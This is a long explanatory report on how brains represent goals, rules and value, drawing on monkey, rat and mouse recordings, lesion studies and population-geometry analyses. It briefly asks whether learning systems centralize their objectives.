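# How brains represent goals and value, and whether learning systems centralize their objectives

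## What it means for a brain to hold a goal in one place

Animals and people pursue goals, such as getting a meal or finishing a task. Neuroscientists disagree about how the brain stores these goals. On one view, a few regions near the front of the brain hold the current goal and rank every option on a single scale of value. Others think goals and preferences are spread across many circuits, which construct them anew in each situation. The same question arises for artificial neural networks, since a network trained on many tasks might hold its objective in one place or spread it throughout the network.

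Mice that are both hungry and thirsty illustrate the disagreement. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, held such mice in front of two spouts, one for water and one for liquid food. After a certain odor, a mouse could lick either spout, and its first lick determined which reward it got. The mice chose water for a run of trials, switched abruptly to food, and later switched back, rather than alternating or satisfying one need before turning to the other. When hunger and thirst were roughly balanced, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time.

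At least two mechanisms could make a mouse lick the water spout. Its brain might hold a number for each option, say 12 for water and 4 for food, and choose the larger. Thirst would raise the number for water and drinking would lower it. Or its brain might hold only something like an instruction: when thirsty, and after a water trial, lick the water spout with probability 0.9. That instruction contains no measure of how good water is or how much better it is than food. An observer can't tell from the licks alone which mechanism a mouse uses, because a mouse that compares values and gives a small bonus to repeating its last choice would produce the same long runs at one spout.

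### Goals, rules, rewards, values and policies

In this report, a goal is an outcome that a system organizes its behavior to bring about. Researchers do not agree on a definition. *Continuous goal representations* (Senftleben, Frisch and colleagues, 2025) found that "goal" has been used to mean a mental set, an attentional template (a picture of the thing to look for), a task rule and a control representation. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) instead defines a goal as a ranking of the courses of experience an agent might have, each described by how likely its various events are. For example, a hungry rat in a maze gives the highest rank to routes that probably end at food, but ranks the routes differently when thirsty. Because definitions vary, a laboratory that finds neurons for "look for green" can report a goal representation without having found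 anything about what the animal wants.

A task rule maps situations to correct actions, for new stimuli as well as familiar ones. "Choose the picture that matches the last one" is a rule because it works even for pictures the animal has never seen. A monkey may follow it only to get juice, so the rule and the goal can be separate.

Reward is the payoff from an event, expressed as a number in theories of learning. Value is a number for how good an option is to the chooser. In reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of learning by trial and error, value usually means the total reward that a learner expects from some point onward. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) use a narrower sense, the worth of a single item measured in a common currency, which is a scale that also covers water, food and free time.

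A policy maps situations to the probabilities of actions, and it need not contain values. In Hayden and Niv's example, four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that adjusts its tendencies directly may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. These weights earn the most juice possible, but they don't record that the fourth action was as good as the third, or that the second was better than the first.

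### Five regions

Five brain regions come up often in this debate. The lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the front of the brain, is linked to working memory and control, and some of its neurons fire differently depending on which rule applies. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) sits above the eyes and receives signals from vision, taste, smell and touch. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) describes two leading theories of what the OFC represents: the values of options, or the structure of the task the animal is doing.

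Human imaging studies most often find value signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* proposes that the OFC represents value on a continuous scale and the vmPFC chooses between values. The anterior cingulate cortex is toward the front of each hemisphere's inner surface. Its activity tends to follow the value of a first offer and then, once a second offer appears, the difference in value between the two. The striatum, deep beneath the cortex, helps to select actions and to learn from reward.

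### What each method can show

Recording from single neurons gives the most detailed view. A thin electrode picks up the electrical spikes of individual cells, and researchers compare the spikes with what the animal sees, does and receives. Richman and colleagues recorded through four probes at once. About 20% of the neurons, from the frontal cortex down to the hypothalamus and midbrain, carried information about the coming choice in the second before the odor arrived. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show whether the mouse would have chosen differently if those cells had been silent.

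Functional MRI covers the whole brain of a living person without surgery, but it measures blood oxygen, not neural firing. Researchers usually assume that busy neurons draw in more fresh blood than they need, so a stronger signal means more activity. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* by estimating oxygen use directly in 40 people as they did calculations and recalled memories. In about 40% of the voxels (small cubes of tissue) with a significant signal change, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. Signal increases matched changes in oxygen use better than decreases did. Across the regions where the signal fell during calculation, they found no overall drop in oxygen use. *Task-evoked deactivations* reported a similar mismatch in the right lateral prefrontal cortex, where glucose use rose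 during a card-sorting task while the MRI signal stayed flat or fell.

Lesions, meaning lasting damage, provide causal evidence. They can show that damage to a region is enough to impair an ability, although *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* cautions that damage elsewhere might do the same. Lesions can also narrow down what a region is for. Barack describes monkeys with OFC damage that learned which object went with which food as well as healthy monkeys did, but kept choosing a food they had just eaten their fill of, as if they could not update its value.

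Inactivation temporarily silences a brain region. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) inactivated the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a patch of cortex toward the back of the brain, on one side in four monkeys. The monkeys judged visual displays and answered with an eye movement. At first they avoided answers on the side opposite the silenced tissue. In most sessions this bias had nearly vanished by 500 trials, even though LIP was still silent. So even when inactivating a region has no effect, the region may have been doing the job beforehand.

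*Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* describes experiments in which silencing LIP shifted free choices but did not affect judgments of motion. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that earlier studies of motion judgments silenced only a fraction of the relevant neurons, which may explain the difference.

Stimulation adds activity instead of removing it. Richman and colleagues used light to switch on thirst-sensing neurons in mice that were hungry but not thirsty. The mice tended to switch from food to water, and they kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off. An experiment like this shows that the activity can change behavior, but not that ordinary choices depend on it.

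### Why a correlate may not be a representation

Suppose a person looks at apples and decides whether to eat them, and some brain area responds more to the ripe ones. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, use this case to show why the area may not represent ripeness or help guide the decision. If every ripe apple in the experiment is red, the area may be responding to redness, and only testing apples that stay green when ripe would reveal this. Activity may also spill into the area from a neighboring one without contributing to the decision, or the area may be monitoring what the person does.

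Pohl and colleagues measure how much a response reveals about a feature with a ratio they call sensitivity:

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

Here H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature s before anyone looks at the brain, and I(s; r) is how much of that uncertainty the neural response r removes. If food and water are equally likely choices, H(s) is 1 bit, and a neuron whose activity removes 0.6 bits then scores 0.6. Even a perfect score of 1 would not show that the rest of the brain uses the signal, which Pohl and colleagues treat as a separate property called functionality.

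Value is especially hard to isolate because a better option also attracts more attention, prompts a more vigorous movement and makes a particular action more likely. Researchers also estimate value from choices, so, as Hayden and Niv argue, anything that influences choice will correlate with it.

### "As if" value and causal value

Economists have long assigned values to options regardless of whether the brain contains those values. If someone always picks water over juice, juice over milk and water over milk, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 summarize those choices and can be used to predict the next one. The person behaves as if maximizing a utility function. Hayden and Niv recall the economist Milton Friedman's comparison with a skilled billiards player, who makes shots as if using geometry but may not know any. A mouse running on a pure policy could also be described by a utility function if its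 choices were consistent enough.

A causal value signal is a stronger claim. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, separates "axiomatic" models, which merely reflect preferences, from "mechanistic" ones, in which the brain places options on a dimension of value and their positions there help to cause the choice. (Whether choice needs such a scale at all is a live dispute.)

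Consistent choices therefore can't prove that a value signal exists, nor can inconsistent choices rule one out. Suppose employers are split evenly between candidate A, who has the better personality, and candidate B, who has the better work ethic. Add a third candidate who closely resembles A, and A's share drops by about half while B's hardly changes. Standard utility theory can't explain this pattern. Sripada points to a model that can, in which attention wanders between the two qualities as evidence of value builds up for each candidate. Whenever attention is on personality, A and the new candidate split the wins.

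### Value for choosing and value for learning

A value signal can also affect behavior without playing a direct part in the current choice. A policy-gradient learner, for example, starts with arbitrary probabilities for its actions, acts, and adds up the reward that follows. It then slightly raises the probabilities of actions that came before high totals and lowers the others. After many rounds, these probabilities, called its policy, can approach the best available. The learner chooses each action using only these probabilities.

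An actor-critic learner has two parts. The critic estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation, and the gap between expected and actual reward adjusts the action tendencies stored in the actor. Sripada counts the reward totals in both designs as a common currency used during learning. Hayden and Niv stress that nobody could read the values of individual options out of either the actor or the critic. Both points seem right, since a system can use a common currency while learning without storing a value for each option to compare when it chooses.

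*Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) describes a rat experiment that separates the role of value in learning from its role in choice. A rat chose between two choice ports, then had to visit whichever of two outcome ports opened. One choice port led to the first outcome port 80% of the time and to the second 20% of the time, and the other choice port had the reverse odds. One outcome port gave water 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds flipped without warning. The rat learned the values of the outcome ports, but to choose, it had to work out the values of the choice ports from them. Once the rat has fully learned the odds, the better choice port has a value of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the worse one has a value of 0.32.

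Neurons in the OFC tracked the values of the outcome ports, but only weakly tracked those of the choice ports. Silencing the OFC changed the rats' behavior. The researchers' model reproduced this change only when they disrupted value's role in learning, not its role in choice. At least in this task, the OFC seems to supply expectations to a learning process elsewhere in the brain, which then shapes later choices.

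### Four tests for a centralized objective

A centralized objective is one that a system holds in a single representation that an observer can read out, that serves across contexts, that drives behavior and that has no substitute elsewhere in the system. The four tests that follow from this definition are specific to this reference and are not an accepted standard in neuroscience. The closest published framework is that of Pohl and colleagues, who ask whether a response carries information about a feature, varies with little else, ignores other features and is used. But their framework concentrates on representations of the state of the world, and it does not include a test for whether another representation could serve as a substitute.

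1. Is it readable? The mice pass. From activity before the odor, Richman and colleagues could predict food or water on trials they had kept out of the decoder's training. The juice learner with weights 0, 0, 1 and 0 fails as a store of value, since no decoder could recover 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops from it.

2. Is it shared across contexts? Hayden and Niv propose a demanding check: two cues worth 0.1 ml of juice each, shown together for the first time, should evoke the same response as a single cue worth 0.2 ml. Neurons that did this across different rewards and settings would pass. Some OFC neurons they discuss appear to fail, firing weakly for an option when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. A defender of value coding can reply that the neurons were only rescaling to the range on offer.

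3. Is it causally used? The thirst-sensing neurons pass, because switching them on moved mice toward water. An area that merely catches spillover from its neighbor fails, however well a decoder can read ripeness from it. The answer can also depend on the moment: on Miller and colleagues' evidence, the rat OFC passes for learning and fails for directly driving choice.

4. Is it the only one that does the job? The silenced LIP tissue fails, since the monkeys' decisions recovered without it. Fruit flies come closer to a pass. In *A Single NPFR Neuropeptide F Receptor Neuron That Regulates Thirst Behaviors*, silencing a group of neurons reduced water seeking in thirsty flies, and activating the group increased it in flies that had already had enough water. The paper calls these neurons necessary and sufficient. But a reduction is a weaker result than a loss, and it leaves room for other neurons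 to carry part of the load. For a clean pass, the behavior would have to disappear and stay gone for as long as the neurons stayed silent.

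## Neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex that follow rules and goals

Rules are easier to study than goals, because an experimenter can change the rule on every trial and see which neurons change with it. Wallis, Anderson and Miller (2001), in *Single neurons in prefrontal cortex encode abstract rules*, did this with two monkeys and a matching game. A brief cue at the start of each trial signaled the rule. The monkey held a lever and looked at a picture, and 1.5 seconds after the picture vanished, another appeared. Under the match rule, the monkey had to let go of the lever if the two pictures were the same, and under the nonmatch rule, if they were different. Otherwise it kept holding until a third picture appeared, when it always had to let go.

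A neuron that seems to follow a rule might only be responding to the cue that signals it, so Wallis and colleagues gave each rule two cues from different senses. For one monkey, a drop of juice or a blue background meant "match", and no juice or a green background meant "nonmatch". For the other monkey, low and high tones replaced the colors. A neuron that tracks the rule should respond alike to juice and blue, which have nothing physical in common, and differently to blue and green.

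The researchers also introduced four new pictures every day, so the monkeys couldn't rely on what they had learned about old ones. The two monkeys answered correctly 92% and 84% of the time overall, and together 70% of the time when they first saw a picture. Guessing would give 50%, so they had learned something that carried over to new pictures, although they did better once a picture was familiar.

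Of the 492 neurons, 200 (41%) fired at different rates under the two rules, regardless of which cue and picture the monkey had seen. About half of these fired more for match and half for nonmatch. One neuron averaged 25 spikes a second during the delay under the match rule and 13 under the nonmatch rule. Only 14% of the neurons fired differently depending on which picture the monkey was remembering. Another 34% fired most for one cue. This could be a simple reaction to juice or color, or a response to the combination of cue and rule, known as mixed selectivity.

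Preparing to let go can't explain the rule signal, because the monkeys didn't yet know whether the next picture would match. They could also expect the same reward under both rules, and their error rates differed by only 0.1 percentage points. The rule can therefore be read from the neurons' activity, and the signal is shared across two senses and many pictures. This doesn't establish that the monkeys used the signal. Wallis and colleagues analyzed only correct trials, so their results don't show whether it weakened before a mistake.

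### How a rule could steer the rest of the brain

Miller (2000) reviewed recordings from monkeys and argued that the prefrontal cortex extracts regularities from experience and supplies rules that guide thought and action. The next year, Miller and Jonathan Cohen proposed that prefrontal neurons provide this guidance by maintaining a pattern of activity that represents the goal and the means of reaching it. In their theory, this pattern biases processing in other parts of the brain, where most of it takes place.

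In the Stroop task, someone sees the word GREEN printed in red ink and has to name the ink color. Two pathways lead from the page to speech, one for reading words and one for naming colors, and they compete. Reading is more practiced, so its pathway is stronger and would by itself make the person say "green". The instruction to name the ink sets off a pattern of prefrontal activity that lasts throughout the task. This pattern sends extra excitation to the color pathway, so it wins and the person says "red". If this turns out well, a reward signal strengthens the connections involved, so a similar situation will more easily bring back the same pattern.

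On this theory, the prefrontal cortex has to hold "name the ink" but not "red". Likewise, the monkeys' match neurons would only need to boost the connections from "same" to letting go, without comparing any pictures. The prefrontal cortex would then be a central store for the current goal, but not for most of the knowledge needed to reach it.

The theory also predicts that cutting off the prefrontal signal will change activity in the regions it biases. Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026), in *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, tested a similar prediction in rats that ran through the same maze with different sets of goals. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex (on the inner side of the frontal lobe), the nucleus reuniens (a relay in the thalamus) and the hippocampus (which maps the rat's surroundings) differed depending on which set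 of goals applied. Silencing the nucleus reuniens weakened the goal signal in the hippocampus. This is good evidence that one region's goal signal depends on input from another, although a rat's medial prefrontal cortex is at best a rough counterpart of a monkey's lateral prefrontal cortex.

### Strategies and targets

In the matching game, the rule determines the correct response as soon as the second picture appears, but animals often have less specific rules to follow. Genovesio, Brasted and colleagues (2005), in *Prefrontal cortex activity related to abstract response strategies*, trained monkeys to choose by comparing each trial with the one before. A symbol appeared on a screen with three squares around it, and the monkey moved its eyes to one of the squares. It had to pick the same square as last time if the symbol was the same, and one of the other two if the symbol had changed.

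Suppose a monkey saw a red symbol and looked at the square on the right. If the red symbol comes up again, looking right always earns a drop of fluid. If a blue symbol comes up, looking right earns nothing, while looking at the top or left square earns fluid half the time. Marcos and Genovesio (2016), in *Determining Monkey Free Choice Long before the Choice Is Made*, explain that rewarding these switches only half the time kept the monkeys from associating any symbol with a particular square. The monkeys followed the strategies, repeating their choice when the symbol repeated and switching when it changed, on 83% to 96% of trials.

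Many prefrontal neurons fired differently depending on whether the monkey was staying or shifting. In a later block of trials, the same symbols each had one fixed correct square. Some neurons were selective for choosing by these fixed pairings and others for choosing by strategy, so the activity depended on how the monkey made its choice as well as on what it saw.

Other neurons tracked the square itself, which the researchers call a spatial goal. Genovesio, Brasted and Wise (2006), in *Representation of future and previous spatial goals by separate neural populations*, found that some cells reflected the square the monkey was about to choose and others the square it had chosen last, but few reflected both. They suggest that this separation prevents errors, since an animal that confused the two might needlessly repeat a finished goal or never pursue a pending one. *Cycles of goal silencing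 and reactivation underlie complex problem-solving* reports that, in problems with two targets, frontal activity reflected both the target the animal was choosing and the one left for later.

Marcos and Genovesio found that activity in some of these neurons showed a bias toward one square before the symbol appeared. They looked at trials where the symbol changed, so the monkey could pick either of two squares. In 42 neurons that signaled the target during both the decision and the eye movement, activity began to differ between upcoming choices 900 milliseconds before the symbol appeared. Neurons that signaled the target only around the time of the movement showed no early difference. The early activity can't have been a final decision, because on a third of all trials the symbol repeated and the monkey had to choose its previous square again.

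Goal signals in individual prefrontal neurons often change between remembering a goal and acting on it. *A Network Activity Reconfiguration Underlies the Transition from Goal to Action* (Marcos, Tsujimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports that only a minority of prefrontal neurons signaled the goal both while the monkey held it in memory and while it selected an action. Those neurons were as likely to switch which goal they preferred as to keep the same one. Someone who used such a neuron's activity during the memory period to learn to tell a blue target from a red one could therefore get the answer backwards once the monkey acted.

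The outcome the monkeys wanted was fluid on every trial, not a square. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement* (Koszeghy and Passecker, 2026) defines a goal as a desired future state and explicitly excludes the place where the outcome arrives. The paper proposes that a loop between the vmPFC and the ventral (lower) striatum selects goals, while separate loops select strategies and actions. Its evidence includes two patients who received electrical stimulation of the ventral striatum. Within a minute, one said he planned to visit Cologne Cathedral, which he did the next day, and the other said she wished to take up bowling again. Two anecdotes can't locate goals in the brain, but these plans fit the paper's definition of a goal, unlike the left-hand square.

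Even the evidence for goal locations is mixed. Böhm and Lee (2020), in *Canonical goal-selective representations are absent from prefrontal cortex*, had rats remember which of several locations to run to, from different starting points and by different routes, so that no single turn or path identified the destination. They found no memory of the current destination in the rate, order, timing or joint variation of prefrontal firing. Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021), in *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*, did find neurons that indicated a rat's next destination throughout its journey, even when the rat was about to go to the wrong place, but these neurons were in the OFC.

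### What damage does to rule following

People with frontal lobe damage have trouble with rules. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by color, shape or number. The examiner says only whether each choice is right, and changes the rule without warning. Brenda Milner reported in 1963 that patients who had part of the lateral frontal lobe removed to treat epilepsy tended to keep sorting by the old rule. Their errors alone don't reveal the cause. A patient might learn too little from the feedback, or might work out the new rule but fail to keep it in mind.

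Capkova, Ainsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating Frontal Lobe Lesion Induced Deficits in Rule Value Learning*, tried to separate these possibilities by reanalyzing data from 18 monkeys. Each monkey saw a sample shape and then touched one of three others. One matched the sample's color, one matched its form, and one matched neither. Only a match under the current rule, color or form, earned a food pellet. The rule switched once the monkey averaged 85% correct over 20 trials. The monkeys did ten daily sessions before surgery and ten after. Surgeons removed a different part of the frontal lobe in each of five groups.

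The researchers fitted the choices with a model in which each rule has a value, V, that changes after the monkey uses it:

new V = V + α(r − V)

Here r is 1 if a pellet arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is the reward prediction error. If a rule with a value of 0.5 earns a pellet, an α of 0.75 raises the value to 0.875, while an α of 0.37 raises it only to 0.685. The model has one α for trials with a pellet and another for trials without. The last column below gives the chance that a monkey repeated its choice of rule after a pellet it had good reason to expect. Such pellets mostly came when the monkey already knew the rule. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

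| Damaged area | Rules completed per session | α after a pellet | α after no pellet | Repeats a known rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal sulcus | 11.4 to 8.7* | 0.48 to 0.39 | 0.86 to 0.82 | 0.83 to 0.77* |
| OFC | 13.1 to 6.0* | 0.75 to 0.37* | 0.96 to 0.69* | 0.88 to 0.70* |
| Anterior cingulate | 11.4 to 7.4* | 0.49 to 0.27 | 0.92 to 0.64* | 0.81 to 0.74 |
| Upper dorsolateral | 13.0 to 13.3 | 0.73 to 0.71 | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.89 to 0.89 |
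| Frontal pole | 13.8 to 14.0 | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.99 to 0.99 | 0.89 to 0.92 |

The principal sulcus is a groove that runs along the lateral prefrontal cortex. Monkeys with damage there completed fewer rules, but their learning rates barely changed, whereas damage to the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) roughly halved learning from pellets. The monkeys with principal sulcus damage learned what a rule was worth but followed it less consistently. Capkova and colleagues conclude that this tissue keeps the current rule in working memory, and they cite earlier work in which monkeys with this damage had particular difficulty when the gaps between trials were longer.

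I'd expect the broad contrast to hold up better than the details, if only because each group had just three or four monkeys.

The principal sulcus group's probability of repeating a known rule fell from 0.83 to 0.77. The anterior cingulate group's fell by about as much, though that decline was not statistically significant, so the drop alone doesn't distinguish the principal sulcus group. That group was distinctive because it combined the drop with nearly normal learning rates.

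Monkeys without the principal sulcus still completed eight or nine rules in a session, so some other tissue must be able to carry a rule from trial to trial. The ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, the lower part of the lateral surface, is a candidate. Capkova and colleagues note that monkeys with damage there had been unable to do the task at all, unlike monkeys with the other frontal damage. But they also struggled with a version in which the rule never changed, so they may have lost something more basic than memory for the current rule.

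*Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is required for performance of a strategy implementation task* (Baxter, Gaffan and colleagues, 2009) found that monkeys with ventrolateral damage did badly on a task that needed a strategy to collect rewards efficiently, but adjusted normally when the value of a food changed. Monkeys with orbital damage showed the opposite pattern. This counts against a single prefrontal store that holds both the strategy and the value of the rewards it earns.

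### Why recordings and lesions disagree

The neuroscientists Rich and Averbeck have pointed out that recordings show little difference between prefrontal regions, while lesions show clear differences. In the matching game, for example, 29% of dorsolateral, 24% of ventrolateral and 23% of orbitofrontal neurons were selective for the rule during the delay, shares too close for Wallis and colleagues to tell apart. The gap was larger while the first picture was on the screen, when the shares were 29%, 16% and 18%. Muhammad, Wallis and Miller (2006) note that the rule signal also appeared outside the prefrontal cortex, in parts of the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements.

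Basile, Gerbella and colleagues (2025), in *Encoding of visual stimuli and behavioral goals in distinct anatomical areas*, mapped the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys in more detail. The monkeys watched pictures and videos, and in another task a cue signaled whether to grasp an object or leave it alone. The researchers could decode "grasp" or "leave" from every area they recorded, but other functions were more localized. Neurons toward the back responded selectively to particular pictures, even when the monkey didn't have to act on them, while an area in the middle was most active as the monkey grasped.

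Their "rule" is less abstract than match or nonmatch, however. Once the cue appeared, the monkey knew whether it would move, so some of the widespread signal may have been preparation to move or hold still. The signal was also widespread in the matching game, which rules out such preparation.

Basile and colleagues point out that prefrontal areas are densely interconnected, which could explain the mismatch. A rule signal may spread to neighboring areas that don't use it, and removing one of those areas would do little harm.

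Areas that carry the same signal may also send it to different places. Capkova and colleagues note that the OFC receives highly processed visual information, while the anterior cingulate cortex connects directly to motor areas. The OFC's rule neurons might help assign credit for a pellet, while similar neurons around the principal sulcus maintain the rule until the next trial. This difference would explain why damage to the two areas causes different failures in the same task. It also fits La Camera, Bouret and Richmond (2018), *Contributions of Lateral and Orbital Frontal Regions to Abstract Rule Acquisition*, in which monkeys without an OFC were slower than healthy ones on a task that required the concepts of same and different.

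Powell and Redish (2016), in *Representational changes of latent strategies in rat medial prefrontal cortex*, address a similar puzzle in rats. Recordings from the medial prefrontal cortex reflect whatever strategy the rat is using, but lesions suggest that the region is necessary only for changing strategy. When they changed what earned a reward, the prefrontal pattern shifted after the rats had learned of the change but before they acted on it. A region could therefore carry a strategy all the time yet be needed only when the animal switches. In other cases, recordings and lesions agree. Recordings had suggested that the rat's medial prefrontal cortex predicts upcoming movements, and Lee, Cho and Jo (2026), in *The medial prefrontal cortex is required for prospective navigation*, used lesions to show that rats need it to navigate by looking ahead.

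Basile and colleagues discuss another proposal, "adaptive coding", in which prefrontal neurons adjust to whatever the animal is doing. Hard tasks would then engage neurons across many areas, while easy tasks would reveal each area's specialty. Their own results fit this fairly well, since passive viewing produced some of the clearest differences between areas.

Coarse comparisons may also make prefrontal areas look more alike than they are. Ceccarelli and colleagues (2025) recorded from the dorsolateral, orbital and frontopolar cortex during a strategy task. In all three, likely interneurons, which act on nearby cells, coded the monkey's choice more strongly than likely pyramidal neurons, which include the cells that send signals to distant areas. A count of selective neurons combines the two types. *Triple dissociation of attention and decision computations across prefrontal cortex* compared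 three prefrontal regions in a single task, which controlled the order in which monkeys attended to the options and for how long, and reported different computations in the three regions.

Lesion studies can also overstate or understate a region's role. Surgeons usually remove cortex by suction, which can cut fibers from other regions that pass underneath. Capkova and colleagues acknowledge that suction damage to the OFC has impaired monkeys on some tasks that fiber-sparing damage did not, so cut fibers may account for part of the large OFC effect in their data. Other areas may also compensate for the damage before testing. The monkeys in their study rested for about two weeks before testing resumed, and monkeys with a silenced LIP recovered within hundreds of trials. The normal scores after damage to the frontal pole could mean that the area plays no part in card sorting, or that other areas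 had already taken over its part.

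## How prefrontal activity changes as animals learn to generalize

Wallis and colleagues counted the neurons that distinguished two rules in the matching game, a method that treats each neuron separately. But a cell that receives input from the prefrontal cortex gets signals from many neurons, and the information it can extract depends on how their responses combine. Researchers therefore also describe the population as a whole. They plot the firing rates in each condition as a single point, with one axis for each neuron, and study how the points for different conditions are arranged.

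### Three ways to split four conditions

Suppose a monkey sees a color, blue or green, and then a shape, a square or a diamond. The four possible conditions can be divided into two pairs in three ways. One split separates blue from green, and another separates squares from diamonds. The third puts blue squares and green diamonds on one side, and blue diamonds and green squares on the other. It is called the exclusive-or (XOR) split because blue diamonds and green squares are each either blue or square, but not both.

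Now imagine three neurons that are either active (1) or quiet (0):

| Condition | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue diamond | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green square | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Green diamond | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A linear readout multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. It is a simple model of what one downstream cell could do. With these three neurons, a readout can make every split. It can separate blue from green by putting all the weight on neuron 1, squares from diamonds by putting it all on neuron 2, and make the XOR split by putting it all on neuron 3. The four points are equally far apart, so they form a tetrahedron, and a flat plane can separate any two of its corners from the other two.

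If neurons 1 and 2 stop firing, the points collapse onto one line, with blue squares and green diamonds at one end and blue diamonds and green squares at the other. A readout can still make the XOR split perfectly. But because blue squares and green diamonds now produce identical activity, no choice of weights can recover the color, and a readout of color will be right only half the time.

The tetrahedron has three dimensions and the line has one. Dimensions are hard to count in noisy recordings, so researchers often use shattering dimensionality, the average accuracy of linear readouts over all even splits. It equals 1 for the tetrahedron and (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.67, for the line.

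### Neurons that respond to combinations

If neuron 3 alone stops firing, the points form a flat square. A readout can still recover color and shape, but not XOR. In neurons 1 and 2, the activity for a blue square plus the activity for a green diamond always equals the activity for a blue diamond plus that for a green square. The same is true of any weighted sum of the two neurons' activity. The weighted sums for the first pair therefore can't both be above a threshold while those for the second pair are both below it.

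Most prefrontal neurons have mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to several variables at once. A neuron might fire 3 extra spikes for blue, 2 extra for a square, and 5 extra for a blue square. This is linear mixed selectivity, because the responses add. Like the flat square, a population made up only of such neurons doesn't allow the XOR split. That split requires at least some nonlinear mixed selectivity, where the response to a combination differs from the sum of the responses to its parts, as in a neuron that fires only for blue squares.

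Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, argued that these mixed responses are useful. They analyzed recordings from monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. Even after they eliminated individual neurons' selectivity for one aspect of the task, they could decode that aspect from the population. Nonlinear mixing also let linear readouts produce many more responses than specialized neurons would. When the monkeys made errors, the dimensionality of the activity collapsed, which suggests that correct performance depended on high dimensionality.

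Other recordings contain less of this mixing. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas, with more in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex than in the posterior parietal cortex. A small amount may be enough, since in the example above a single neuron turns the square into a tetrahedron.

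### Testing a decoder on conditions it has not seen

High dimensionality can make it harder to generalize. Suppose a decoder learns to tell blue from green using only squares, and is then tested on diamonds. In the tetrahedron, neurons 1 and 3 are both active for blue squares and quiet for green ones, so the decoder gives them equal weight. Blue squares score 2 and green squares score 0, which puts the threshold at 1. But a blue diamond activates only neuron 1 and a green diamond activates only neuron 3, so both score 1 and the decoder performs at chance.

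In the flat square, neuron 3 is silent, so the decoder relies on neuron 1 and identifies the color of every diamond correctly. Color is then in an abstract format, meaning a decoder trained on some conditions also works on others. Trying a decoder on conditions it wasn't trained on therefore precisely tests whether a representation is shared across contexts.

An arrangement between the two has the advantages of both. If neurons 1 and 2 fire twice as strongly, the decoder trained on squares gives neuron 1 a weight of 2 and neuron 3 a weight of 1. Blue squares score 5 and green squares 0, so the threshold is 2.5. Blue diamonds score 4 and green diamonds 1, so the decoder classifies both correctly. A readout can also make the XOR split because neuron 3 is still active.

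| Arrangement | Splits a readout can make | Splits in an abstract format |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | Color, shape, XOR | None |
| Flat square | Color, shape | Color, shape |
| Line | XOR | XOR |
| Stretched tetrahedron | Color, shape, XOR | Color, shape |

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, found something like the stretched tetrahedron in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. For two of the images, a correct response earned a drink. For the other two, it only avoided a delay. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every image reversed without warning. The monkeys usually got the next image wrong, but then did better than chance on images they had not yet seen since the reversal. They had apparently inferred that all the responses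 had changed together.

The task used four images in two contexts, each with its own set of responses, which made eight conditions. Eight conditions can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus, the anterior cingulate cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Just before an image appeared, they could decode most of the 35 splits in all three areas, but few were in an abstract format. All three areas represented the current context and whether the last trial had brought a reward in an abstract format, but only the two frontal areas represented the monkey's last action this way.

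The format also changed within a trial. After an image appeared, a decoder could identify the context from dorsolateral activity about 90% of the time, but decoders trained on some conditions did no better than chance on the rest, so the conditions did not share a format for context at that point.

On error trials, generalization across conditions got significantly worse for context in all three areas, while ordinary decoding of context did not drop significantly. This is only weak evidence that the abstract format mattered more to the monkeys' performance than the amount of information. The average drops were about the same size, roughly 0.07 for generalization and 0.06 for decoding in the dorsolateral cortex, and the decoding estimates were much noisier.

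### Two monkeys learn an exclusive-or rule

Bernardi and colleagues began recording only after the monkeys had mastered the task, so their data don't show how the arrangement developed. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded from two macaques from the first day they saw a new task. On each trial, a color appeared and then a shape. Only blue followed by a square, or green followed by a diamond, led to a reward. Neither color nor shape alone predicted the reward, so the monkeys had to learn the XOR rule. The shapes were also either narrow or broad, but their width never affected the reward.

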